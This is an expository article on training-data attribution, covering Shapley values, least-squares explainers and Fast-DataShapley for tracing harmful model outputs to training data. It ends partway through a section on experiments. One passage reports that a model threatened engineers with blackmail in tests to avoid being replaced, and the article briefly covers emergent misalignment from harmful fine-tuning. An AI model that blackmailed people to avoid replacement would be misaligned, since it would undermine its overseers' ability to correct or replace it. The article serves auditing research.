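# Amortised Shapley estimation for tracing harmful model outputs to training data

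## What does it mean to trace a harmful output to training data with Shapley values?

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to something a machine-learning model does. The models here are language models, which learn to produce text by adjusting a large number of internal parameters to fit a body of documents. Developers usually pretrain them on a huge, mixed collection of documents, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune them on a smaller set of examples picked to shape their behaviour. Harmful text can enter at either stage.

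When a language model produces a harmful output, its developer or an outside inspector may want to know which training examples are responsible. The prompt and the output together are the query, and an audit is an inspection that looks for the query's causes in the training data and acts on what it finds. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) gives an example of the task in which a model is fine-tuned on a mix of harmless and harmful examples, and a prompt then draws a harmful reply from it. An attribution method must rank the harmful examples above the harmless ones. The paper treats the harmful examples as the right answer because they are, intuitively, the influential ones. That is plausible, but it is weaker than showing that the reply would disappear without them.

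An auditor might use the results to decide which documents to remove, which data source to hold responsible, and whether training on a cleaned dataset would produce a safe model.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied how removing training data affects emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations as well. They scored the harmful fine-tuning examples by attribution and found that filtering the data by score could substantially strengthen or weaken the effect. The scores worked less well on models other than the one that had produced them. A black-box rating of how harmful each example was also picked out consequential examples, and it is a much simpler baseline against which to judge attribution.

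Responsibility for a harmful output can fall on a whole class of text rather than a single document. In tests before its release, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting as a set of fictional ethical dilemmas and gives blackmail to avoid a shutdown as the example. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic believed the behaviour came originally from "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Measuring the responsibility of such a class requires a total over all the text in it. An auditor who wanted to hold a data vendor or a website responsible would need the same kind of total over everything that source had supplied.

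It is harder to predict how a model will behave after training on a cleaned dataset. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports an experiment on the language model OLMo 3. For each of seven behaviours, researchers ranked fine-tuning documents by several attribution methods, then removed the top 10% or 25%. For six of the behaviours, this did no better than removing documents at random. A ranking that looks sensible may therefore still be a poor guide to what the next training run will produce.

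### Utility and leave-one-out

Each of these decisions requires comparing models trained on different data. Let $D$ be the full training set of $n$ examples, and let $S$ be any subset of $D$. The utility function $v(S)$ is the score that a model trained only on $S$ would get on the query, for example the probability it assigns to the harmful output. If $S$ is empty, $v(S)$ is the model's score before any of this training.

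Most work on the value of data uses a different score, namely accuracy or loss on a held-out test set, and so treats high utility as good. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, moved to single queries: their utility is the confidence with which a classifier trained on the subset assigns a given label to a given input. An audit of harmful text takes over that definition with the sign of the judgement reversed. High utility is now bad, and a document with a positive value is one that pushed the model towards the harmful output. (Probability is only one possible score, and for long outputs it may not be the best.)

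The simplest measure of a document's contribution is leave-one-out, the change in utility when one example is removed from the full training set:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Leave-one-out attribution measures a document's effect on the output by retraining the model without it, which takes one extra training run per document. Influence functions approximate this effect without the extra runs, by using gradients to estimate how the model would change if one example's weight in training changed slightly.

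Leave-one-out measures a document's effect only when all the other documents are present. If one of them says much the same thing, the measured effect nearly vanishes. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why leave-one-out scores for language models are unreliable. It adds that the scores tend to be small and noisy, so the same example can look helpful in one sample of the data and harmful in another, even though the task has not changed.

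### The Shapley value

The alternative comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can obtain by working together. The Shapley value, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. It has since become a central solution concept of the field (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied it to machine learning under the name data Shapley, with training examples as the players and model training as the game. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) proposed the same use.

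Imagine that the documents enter the training set one at a time, in a random order, and that a fresh model is trained after each arrival. Each document receives the change in utility that its arrival brings about, which is its marginal contribution. The Shapley value of a document is the average of its marginal contributions over every order in which the documents could arrive. Written over subsets instead of orders, it is

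$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of document $i$ to the subset $S$. The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of the same size as $S$ that exclude $i$, so dividing by it gives the average contribution at each size. The factor $1/n$ averages these with equal weight over the $n$ possible sizes, from the empty set up to every document except $i$. Leave-one-out uses only the average at the largest size, where $S$ contains every document except $i$.

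Four axioms single out this formula. In plain words:

- **Efficiency.** The values of all documents add up to the total change in utility, $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. Nothing is left over and nothing is counted twice.
- **Symmetry.** Two documents that make the same difference to every subset get the same value.
- **Null player.** A document that never changes the utility, whatever it joins, gets zero.
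- **Linearity.** If the utility is a sum of several utilities, a document's value is the sum of its values for each. An auditor with fifty harmful outputs can value the data for each one and add up the results.

Leave-one-out satisfies all the Shapley conditions except efficiency. It gives zero to a document that never matters, treats interchangeable documents alike, and adds up across utilities. Ghorbani and Zou listed only these three conditions (with additivity for linearity), so they were not quite right to state that leave-one-out fails conditions of this kind, or to conclude that the three fix the Shapley formula up to a constant. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) accordingly places leave-one-out among the semivalues, a family of measures that results from dropping the efficiency axiom. The case for Shapley values over leave-one-out therefore depends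 a good deal on whether an auditor wants the blame to add up to the whole harm.

### An example with three documents

Suppose a training set has three documents. A and B are near-duplicates that each teach the harmful answer, and C is irrelevant. A model gives the harmful output a probability of 0.41 if it was trained with A, B or both, and 0.01 if it was trained with neither.

Leave-one-out gives all three documents a score of zero. Removing either A or B leaves the other in place, so the probability stays at 0.41, and removing C never changes it. An auditor who relied on these scores would conclude that no document was responsible for the 0.40 rise in the output's probability.

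For the Shapley values there are six orders of arrival to consider:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

In each order, whichever of the two harmful documents comes first gets the full 0.40 of credit. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2, and the third document has a value of 0. The values add up to 0.40, as the efficiency property requires.

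The equal split holds generally. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that if someone adds an exact copy of a dataset to the original, every example and its copy receive the same value. The paper treats this as a defect because a reseller could copy other people's data and claim half the payment. For blame, an equal split seems fair when two documents taught the model the same harm. But the shares shrink as the number of copies grows. With forty near-duplicates instead of two, each would get 0.01, and an auditor who removed only documents with values above 0.05 would remove none of them. A Shapley value also doesn't predict the effect of deleting a single document. For example, A has a value of 0.2, but deleting A alone changes nothing.

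Evidence from real data suggests that the difference between Shapley values and leave-one-out matters. Ghorbani and Zou mislabelled 600 of 3,000 messages in a spam dataset and 100 of 1,000 images in each of two image datasets, then inspected the examples from the lowest value upwards. They found the wrong labels with the fewest inspections when they used Shapley values. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with one of the three models, a logistic regression, and about as well as random inspection with the other two.

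Wang, Lin and colleagues prove a theorem about unstable signs. If an example is harmful on average at every subset size, the chance that resampling the other data gives it the wrong sign is at most the variance of its score divided by the square of the score's mean. This bound is no larger for the Shapley value than for leave-one-out if an example's average effect shrinks as the dataset grows and the variance averaged over all sizes does not exceed the variance at the largest size. Comparing upper bounds does not show which measure errs more often in practice, but their experiments also found the Shapley value more consistent.

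The players can be whole sources, such as websites, vendors or annotators, instead of single documents. This lets an auditor assign responsibility to a source. Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres as suppliers of patient records for predicting cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that its records made the model worse. Ghorbani and Zou found that age, the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, did not differ significantly between diagnosed and healthy patients in the Nottingham data. They present this as a hypothesis about the cause, which the Shapley value alone could not explain. The value of a source treated as one player may differ from the sum of the values its documents would get as separate players.

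A Shapley value also depends on the learning algorithm. Ghorbani and Zou recomputed the values of the same 22 centres for ten cancers with three kinds of model and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was about 0.5 between logistic regression and random forests, 0.42 between random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and 0.32 between nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression. For one cancer the correlation was negative. The Shapley value of a document or source is therefore defined only for a particular training procedure, query and set of other data.

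### Why exact values need $2^n$ models, and how sampling helps

The formula for a single document uses $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of $D$, with and without that document, and there are $2^n$ such subsets. (The number of orders, $n!$, grows faster, but many orders pass through the same subsets.) In general, the only way to find $v(S)$ is to train a model on $S$ and test it. Three documents need eight models, and twenty need about a million. A fine-tuning set of 300 examples would need more models than there are atoms in the observable universe, and treating the 22 health centres as players would still require about 4.2 million.

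The usual way round this is permutation sampling. It draws on the definition by orders:

1. Draw a random order of the documents.
2. Train a model on the first document, then a new model on the first two, and so on to the end.
3. Credit each document with the change in utility at its arrival.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average the credits that each document has received.

Because every order is equally likely, the average is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value, and it becomes more precise with more orders. In the three-document example, a single order would put all the blame on either A or B, and the even split appears only after averaging several orders.

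Jia and colleagues state how many orders are enough for a guarantee. Let $r$ be the range of the utility, $\epsilon$ the permitted error (the length of the vector of errors over all examples) and $\delta$ the permitted chance of exceeding it. Then

$$m = \frac{2 r^2 n}{\epsilon^2} \log \frac{2n}{\delta}$$

orders suffice, each with $n$ models to train, which makes the total grow as $n^2 \log n$. For a probability ($r = 1$), a thousand examples, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2.1 million orders and 2.1 billion trained models. This is a worst-case figure and practitioners stop much earlier, once the averages settle. Still, the gap between polynomial and affordable is plain enough.

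Permutation sampling is wasteful partly because each trained model helps to value only two documents, the one just added and the one added next. Jia and colleagues also devised a scheme that draws random subsets and uses the utility of each one to estimate the differences in value between all pairs of documents, which reduces the number of models to the order of $n (\log n)^2$.

Ghorbani and Zou also reduce the computation. As a training set grows, each added example usually changes the model less. Their truncated version of permutation sampling therefore follows each order only until the utility is within a set tolerance of $v(D)$, and gives every later document in that order a contribution of zero. They based the tolerance on the noise in the utility, which they measured by resampling the test set. In the example's order A, C, B, the utility reaches 0.41 as soon as A is added, so the procedure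 can stop there without losing accuracy.

Their checks of the approximation are encouraging but small. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, where they could compute the exact values, the truncated estimates had a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995 with the exact values. On larger synthetic sets, of up to 1,000 points, estimates that followed only the first quarter of each order had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with the untruncated estimates.

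Truncation can also cause errors that matter for safety. Suppose document E teaches a harmful answer and document F teaches the model to refuse, so that the probability of harm is 0.41 with E alone and 0.01 in every other case. The exact Shapley values are 0.2 for E and −0.2 for F. But the utility of the empty set already equals $v(D)$, so the truncated procedure stops before adding either document and gives both zero. An auditor may well meet this extreme case when looking for a harm that later training has covered up, but will not meet it when starting from an output that the full model readily produces.

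Each of these estimates applies to only one query. For another query, an auditor must run every model again, after retraining them if they weren't saved. Amortisation replaces this repeated work by training a second model, the explainer, once in advance. The explainer takes any new query and predicts the Shapley values of all the training examples in a single pass. Sun and colleagues trained such an explainer by weighted least squares, without computing any true Shapley values as training targets.

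## How can a model learn to predict Shapley values it has never been shown?

Training a model usually requires examples of the right answer, but exact Shapley values take too much computation to supply as examples. An explainer can be trained without them because Shapley values also solve a weighted least-squares problem, as Charnes and co-authors showed in 1988. Each term of that problem involves the utility of a single subset, so training can work through the subsets a few at a time.

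### Shapley values as a least-squares fit

Suppose an auditor wants to summarise the utility function with one number $\phi_i$ per document, and to estimate the gain from any subset by adding up the numbers of its documents. Such a sum will rarely match every subset. The auditor therefore looks for the numbers with the smallest total squared error, giving some subsets more weight than others:

$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n} \sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i = v(D)-v(\emptyset)$$

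The condition on the right is the efficiency constraint. The weight depends only on the number of documents in the subset, $k$, and its name is the Shapley kernel:

$$w(k)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

With these weights, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. The sum omits the empty set and the full set, for which the formula would give an infinite weight. Lundberg and Lee (2017) explain in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that an infinite weight amounts to requiring an exact fit, which the constraint enforces. They arrived at the result independently and acknowledged the earlier version from econometrics in a footnote. Van Batenburg (2025) judges their proof incomplete and gives a full one in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*.

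A short argument shows where the kernel comes from. The Shapley values and the least-squares solution have the same total, so it is enough to check that they agree on the difference between any two documents $i$ and $j$. At the best fit, moving a little value from $j$ to $i$ cannot reduce the error. The move makes no difference to subsets that contain both documents or neither. The remaining subsets come in pairs, $T\cup\{i\}$ and $T\cup\{j\}$, where $T$ contains neither document. It follows that $\phi_i-\phi_j$ is a weighted average of

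$$v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})$$

over all such $T$, with weights $w(|T|+1)$. The difference between two Shapley values is an average of the same quantities in which every size of $T$ counts equally. Since there are $\binom{n-2}{|T|}$ sets of each size, each set needs a weight proportional to $1/\binom{n-2}{|T|}$. The kernel has this property, because $\binom{n}{k}k(n-k)=n(n-1)\binom{n-2}{k-1}$.

This is also why very small and very large subsets weigh most. There is only one $T$ with no documents and only one with all $n-2$, but there are very many of middling size. If every size is to have the same total weight, each of the few subsets at the extremes must weigh much more. With ten documents, a subset of one weighs 70 times as much as a subset of five. With a thousand documents, if subsets were drawn in proportion to the kernel, 13% of the draws would contain exactly one document or lack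 exactly one. Only about 15% would have between 250 and 750 documents.

### The three documents again

The earlier example had two near-duplicates, A and B, either of which raises the probability of the harmful output from 0.01 to 0.41, and an irrelevant document C. With $n=3$, the kernel weight is 1/3 for all six subsets of one or two documents, so the weights don't affect the solution. We write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the unknown Shapley values of A, B and C.

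| Subset | Actual rise | Rise according to the sum | Error at the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | $a$ | 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | $b$ | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | $c$ | 0 |
| A, B | 0.40 | $a+b$ | 0 |
| A, C | 0.40 | $a+c$ | 0.20 |
| B, C | 0.40 | $b+c$ | 0.20 |

The efficiency constraint is $a+b+c=0.4$. A and B play identical roles, so $a=b$ and $c=0.4-2a$, and the sum of squared errors becomes

$$2(0.4-a)^2+2a^2+2(0.4-2a)^2$$

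Its derivative, $24a-4.8$, is zero at $a=0.2$. The solution is therefore 0.2, 0.2 and 0, the same values that came from averaging over the six orders of arrival.

Even though the values in this solution are exactly right, their squared error averaged over the six subsets is about 0.027, the lowest the constraint allows. The error remains because A and B are redundant. A alone gives a rise of 0.40, B alone gives 0.40, and the two together still give 0.40, so no fixed values for A and B can add up to match all three results. The error would be zero only if each document added the same amount regardless of what else was in the training set.

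### From one regression per query to one network

Lundberg and Lee used the least-squares problem to explain individual predictions. The players in their game are the features of one input, such as the patches of an image, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it is given only the features in $S$. Their method, KernelSHAP, samples subsets with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel, evaluates the model on each, and solves the least-squares problem over only those subsets. Each evaluation helps to estimate all the values, whereas in permutation sampling it helps to estimate only two.

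Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows. They could not prove that the estimates are unbiased, but the bias they measured was negligible. A variant that they did prove unbiased had much higher variance, so they recommended the original. They also found that the original converges faster if each sampled subset is paired with its complement, the players it leaves out.

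The kernel is the right weight in the least-squares problem, but the theorem doesn't show that it is also the best probability for drawing subsets. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes using it to draw subsets as a heuristic. Musco and Witter instead drew every subset size equally often, adjusted the regression to compensate, and got roughly half the error of the widely used KernelSHAP software.

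KernelSHAP still has to solve a new regression for every query, which takes most of the computation. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) found that the estimates needed more than 100,000 sampled subsets to converge for an image classifier that divides each picture into 196 patches.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022), in *FastSHAP*, replaced the separate regressions with a single neural network, the explainer. Its training loss is the squared error from the least-squares problem, averaged over queries as well as subsets:

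$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_q(S)-v_q(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(q;\theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\phi_i(q;\theta)$ is the network's prediction for player $i$ on query $q$, $v_q$ is the utility function for that query, and the subsets $S$ come up with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. Training repeats the following steps:

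1. Draw a query and a subset.
2. Have the network predict a value for every player.
3. Adjust the predictions so that they satisfy the efficiency constraint.
4. Add up the predicted values of the players in the subset, and compare the sum with the actual gain, $v_q(S)-v_q(\emptyset)$.
5. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the squared difference. (This is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network.)

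Each training step gives the network the gain from one subset, never a Shapley value. The network usually cannot match all these gains at once, but the predictions with the smallest average squared error are the Shapley values. Similarly, if a network is trained only on individual people's heights and ages, the prediction that minimises the squared error is the average height at each age.

Amortisation also saves evaluations because similar queries tend to have similar values, so what the network learns from one query carries over to others. In experiments on tabular data, Jethani and colleagues used only 32 to 64 subsets per input. Training steps based on single subsets are erratic, so they averaged over batches of inputs and paired each subset with its complement, as Covert and Lee had done.

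They tested the trained explainer on datasets with 12 to 96 features and treated the values from running KernelSHAP to convergence as correct. On three of these datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per input to match the explainer's accuracy, and the most efficient form of permutation sampling needed 200 to 500.

The explainer saved more time on images, but the check on its accuracy was weaker. Explaining 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset took the explainer 0.04 minutes and KernelSHAP 454 minutes. Training the explainer took 694 minutes, so its total time is lower than KernelSHAP's beyond about 1,500 images. On a second image dataset, where KernelSHAP was slower and training was quicker, the break-even point was about 135 images. Computing true Shapley values for the images was infeasible, so Jethani and colleagues hid the regions that each method rated highest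 and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. It fell fastest when they used the explainer's ratings. However, when they showed the classifier only the top-rated regions, a version of KernelSHAP with the same utility function did better.

These savings apply when the players are features of an input, where evaluating a subset means running a trained model once. If the players are training documents instead, each evaluation requires training a model, so training the explainer becomes the largest use of compute.

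### Making the values add up

A neural network's raw outputs will not in general satisfy the efficiency constraint. Jethani and colleagues enforce it with a step called additive efficient normalisation, which works out how far the predictions are from the required total and spreads the gap equally over all players:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i+\frac{1}{n}\Big(v_q(D)-v_q(\emptyset)-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi_j\Big)$$

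Suppose an explainer predicts 0.25, 0.19 and 0.02 for A, B and C. These sum to 0.46 but should sum to 0.40, so each prediction is reduced by 0.02, to 0.23, 0.17 and 0. In an audit of training data, this correction needs only the query's scores under the full model and the model before training, so it requires no further training runs if both models are available.

The true values lie on the flat surface where the constraint holds, and normalisation moves the predictions to the nearest point on that surface, so the overall squared error never increases. In the example it falls from 0.0030 to 0.0018, although B's prediction moves from 0.19 to 0.17, which is further from its true value.

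The correction matters because the least-squares problem has a different answer without the constraint. For the three documents, the unconstrained best fit is 0.28, 0.28 and 0.08, which totals 0.64 instead of 0.40 and gives the irrelevant document some of the blame. Its loss is 0.011, lower than the 0.027 of the true Shapley values. Subtracting the excess equally from the three documents gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0 again. This always works because the kernel treats all documents alike, so the unconstrained fit is off by the same amount for every document.

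In principle, then, normalising a perfectly trained explainer's predictions after training would be enough. With real networks, it helps to normalise during training too. On census data, Jethani and colleagues measured an average distance from the true values of 0.050 without normalisation, 0.041 with normalisation only at the end, and 0.023 with normalisation throughout. They also tried adding a penalty to the loss when predictions didn't sum to the correct total, but this generally made the estimates less accurate.

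### When the optimum is exact

Jethani and colleagues prove that an explainer with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values under certain conditions. Its predictions must satisfy the efficiency constraint, and it must be trained on enough queries from the distribution of interest. Training must also find the global minimum of the loss, and the network must be flexible enough to represent the relation between queries and values. If that relation is continuous, meaning that a small change in the query produces only a small change in the values, a large enough network can approximate it to any desired accuracy.

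No actual training run meets all of these conditions, so the theorem is best read as showing that the loss has the right target. Even then, it covers only the kinds of query that training could have drawn, and it gives no guarantee for a harmful query of a kind that never came up in training. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the same loss to explain the behaviour of agents that learn by trial and error, states this limit explicitly: the best explainer is exact for the situations that the agent has a positive probability of meeting.

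An explainer's values are also only as good as the utilities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about KernelSHAP, whose correctness depends on the value function behind the regression's targets. If the utilities come from a proxy model, even a perfect explainer returns the proxy model's Shapley values.

### Why a low loss does not prove accuracy

Since training stops short of the optimum, an auditor would want to know how far the predictions are from the truth. Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025), in *FW-Shapley*, give a bound:

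$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\lVert\phi(q;\theta)-\phi(q)\rVert\big]\le\sqrt{\sigma\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)}$$

The left side is the average length of the vector of all players' errors, where $\phi(q)$ is the true values. On the right, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss the true values would achieve, and $\sigma$ is a positive constant. Panda and colleagues state the bound for a weighted family of values, extending a theorem by Covert and colleagues for ordinary Shapley values. In the ordinary case, $\sigma=2H_{n-1}$, where $H_{n-1}$ is the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n-1}$. This constant grows slowly, from 3 for three documents to about 15 for a thousand and 29 for a million.

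The bound holds because the loss for any one query is a bowl-shaped function of the predicted values, and the bowl is nowhere too flat, so predictions far from the bottom must have a noticeably higher loss. As long as the predictions satisfy the efficiency constraint, the bowl curves equally in every direction, and the squared error for a single query is exactly $\sigma$ times the gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss. For example, suppose an explainer puts all the blame on A and predicts 0.4, 0 and 0. Its loss is 0.053, and the lowest possible is 0.027. Multiplying the gap by $\sigma$, which is 3 here, gives a squared error of 0.08. The distance between the predictions and the true values is the square root of this, 0.28.

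The difficulty is that the auditor can measure $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ but does not know $\mathcal{L}^*$, which depends on how far the utility departs from a simple sum. Suppose the measured loss for a query with three documents is 0.03. If the documents overlap as A and B do, the lowest possible loss is 0.027 and the error is only 0.1. If each document contributes independently of the others, the lowest possible loss is zero and the error is 0.3, which is most of the 0.40 that the auditor wants to divide. The loss is the same in both cases. Finding the lowest possible loss would mean solving the full regression, which gives the Shapley values themselves and makes the explainer unnecessary. (Random variation between training runs makes matters worse by adding to the measured loss even if the predictions are perfect.)

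With many documents, an explainer can be seriously wrong even when its loss is very close to the lowest possible. Suppose 500 of 1,000 documents share a rise of 0.40 equally, but an explainer divides it equally among all 1,000. Its loss exceeds the lowest possible by only about 0.00001, yet it has completely failed to separate the documents that contributed to the rise from those that didn't.

Covert and colleagues concede that the unknown $\mathcal{L}^*$ makes their bound unappealing as a measure of accuracy. They also call the bound loose, but this matters less because, for the exact loss, the slack comes only from averaging over queries. They recommend using the loss to choose between explainers. If two explainers are evaluated on the same queries and subsets, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the same for both, so the one with the lower loss is closer to the true Shapley values on average, in squared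 error. Their six designs for an image explainer had validation losses between 4.31 and 4.33. These losses are enough to identify the best design, but not to determine how much of the 4.31 is error. That requires accurate Shapley values for at least a sample of queries, which Jethani and colleagues computed for their tables.

### Weighted Shapley values

*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) argues that the efficiency axiom is not critical in machine learning. Dropping it allows subset sizes to be weighted unequally, using two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 favours small subsets, raising $\beta$ above 1 favours large ones, and setting both to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value. The paper reports that these weighted values did better than existing methods at finding mislabelled examples, among other tasks.

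To train an explainer for these weighted values, Panda and colleagues needed a least-squares problem with the weighted values as its solution. They multiplied the Shapley kernel by the weight for each subset size, which gives only approximately the right solution. The utility of a subset with $k$ documents enters the values of its own members with the weight for size $k$, but the values of all other documents with the weight for size $k+1$. Their regression uses only the weight for $k$, so they have to assume in their proof that neighbouring weights are nearly equal.

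They defend the assumption by arguing that $n$ is much larger than $\alpha$ or $\beta$, for which they consider values up to 16. The assumption holds for most subset sizes but not all. With $\beta=16$, the weight for two documents is about 16 times the weight for one, and with $\alpha=16$ the same happens in reverse at the largest sizes. These subsets carry very little weight in either case, so the discrepancy is probably small for large $n$, but the solution is not exactly the weighted Shapley value. Even a perfectly trained explainer would reproduce the discrepancy, and the error bound does not account for it.

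The printed proof of the bound also contains a small error. It requires $1-\tilde{w}(n)$ to be positive, where $\tilde{w}(n)$ is the weight for the largest size, but with $\beta=16$ that weight is close to 16, so the factor is negative. The correct factor is $1-\tilde{w}(n)/n$, which is positive, so the proof can be repaired.

The constraint is harder to apply in practice to weighted values. Ordinary Shapley values must add up to the difference between two scores that the auditor can measure, but weighted values have no such known total. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, point out that regression methods for weighted values typically have to estimate the total as well, which introduces a further error.

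## Does Fast-DataShapley avoid retraining, and what has it shown?

Fast-DataShapley needs no retraining for a new query, but training its explainer requires many models, each trained on a different subset of the data. Sun and colleagues published the method at the data-mining conference WSDM in 2026 and tested it on small image classifiers with 100 training examples. In these tests it scored far higher than older estimators, though much of the margin comes from the setup of the comparison.

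Fast-DataShapley was designed to allocate payment. In the scenario it describes, a company earns money from each prediction and divides that money among the suppliers of its training data, in proportion to their Shapley values for that prediction.

### How the explainer learns

The target model is a classifier, and a query consists of an image $x$ and a label $y$. The utility of a subset $S$ is the confidence that a classifier trained only on $S$ has in that label:

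$$v_{x,y}(S)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_S(x)\big)_y$$

Here $f_S(x)$ is the list of raw scores this classifier gives to the possible labels, and softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one.

The explainer takes an image and a label and returns one value per training example. In the experiments, it takes only the image and returns a value for each of the 100 training examples under each of the ten labels, and the values under the query's label are the ones used. The training loop, loss and normalisation are those of Jethani and colleagues, with training examples as the players instead of input features. Each step draws an image, a label (all equally likely) and a subset of the training data, then trains a new classifier on that subset to find the probability it gives to the label for that image.

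Suppose an untrained classifier gives the label "7" a probability of 0.10 for some image, and the full model gives it 0.90. The hundred values must then add up to 0.80. If a classifier trained on 40 of the examples gives the label 0.60, the actual gain over the untrained classifier is 0.50. If the explainer's values for those 40 examples add up to only 0.35, the squared error is 0.0225, and the training step raises those values.

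Jethani and colleagues trained one extra network to handle images with missing parts, and used it to score all their subsets. Fast-DataShapley has no equivalent network for missing training data.

The algorithm published by Sun and colleagues uses each of these subset classifiers for one image and one label. This is wasteful, since a trained classifier can score any number of images and gives the probabilities of all ten labels at once. A batch of queries could therefore share each subset's classifier. Sun and colleagues report total training times but not how many subset classifiers they trained.

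Because subset models can be reused, the paper's main objection to earlier estimators, that they must retrain the target model for every new test sample, is also weaker. They can avoid this if the subset models have been saved. Compared with using saved models, an explainer needs less storage and fewer forward passes, and it may need fewer subsets because it learns from many queries together, but it doesn't save any retraining. Sun and colleagues do not make this comparison.

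An explainer of this kind also covers only a fixed set of training examples. *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that it needs retraining whenever a new example arrives. A developer who keeps adding fine-tuning data would also have to train new subset models, because none of the existing ones were trained on the new examples.

### Three ways to make training cheaper

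The first method of reducing computation, Approximate Fast-DataShapley (AFDS), trains each subset model for only $K$ epochs (passes through its data). Sun and colleagues set $K$ to 10 and raised the learning rate tenfold so that the models would learn more in those epochs. They prove that if the shortened training changes every utility by less than $\epsilon$, no Shapley value changes by more than $2\epsilon$. This guarantee is weak when the Shapley values themselves are small.

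AFDS also changes the total that the values must add up to, because it normalises them using the score of a model trained on all the data for $K$ epochs rather than that of the finished model. If the finished model gives a harmful output a probability of 0.41 but the briefly trained one gives it 0.15, the values account only for the rise to 0.15.

Grouping Fast-DataShapley (GFDS) reduces the number of players by sorting the training examples into $N$ groups, for example by label. To value the examples in one group, it treats each as a separate player and each other group as a single player. With 100 examples in ten equal groups, this leaves 10 + 9 = 19 players and 524,288 possible subsets, compared with about $10^{30}$ for 100 separate players.

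These counts exaggerate the saving, because neither method goes through all the subsets. Sun and colleagues write that the computation needed to train the explainer grows exponentially with the number of training examples, and give this as their reason for stopping at 100. That would be true if training went through every subset, but the training loop only samples them. Their experiments do not show how many samples a larger training set needs for a given accuracy.

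Fast-DataShapley describes GFDS as based on the Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value to players who belong to groups, and for that reason gives no error analysis of its own. But the printed formula is an ordinary Shapley value in the smaller game, and the resulting values need not sum to the correct total. Suppose three documents are near-duplicates, any one of which raises the probability of a harmful output by 0.40. One is alone in its group and the other two share a group. The lone document is in a two-player game and gets 0.20. Each of the other two is in a three-player game and gets 0.133. The total is 0.467, which exceeds the 0.40 to be divided. The Owen values would be 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. In training, the normalisation step forces the total back to 0.40, so the explainer has to learn some compromise between the games.

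The third way to save computation, GFDS+, treats each group as a single player and divides its value evenly among its members. The explainer can either produce only $N$ outputs, which are split afterwards, or keep one output per example, with a penalty added to the loss when members of a group get different values. The even split is accurate if the members contribute equally. But if one document in a group of ten is responsible for a rise of 0.40 and the other nine are harmless, all ten still get 0.04.

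Ten groups form only 1,024 subsets, so someone could train and save a model for each subset, then compute exact group values for any query without an explainer. For classifiers this small, that would have been a practical alternative to GFDS+ and a way to check it.

### The removal experiments

Sun and colleagues used two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten labels. The target model was a small convolutional network, a common design for images, trained on 100 examples, ten per label. The explainer was ResNet-50, a much larger image network already trained on other images, with a new final part.

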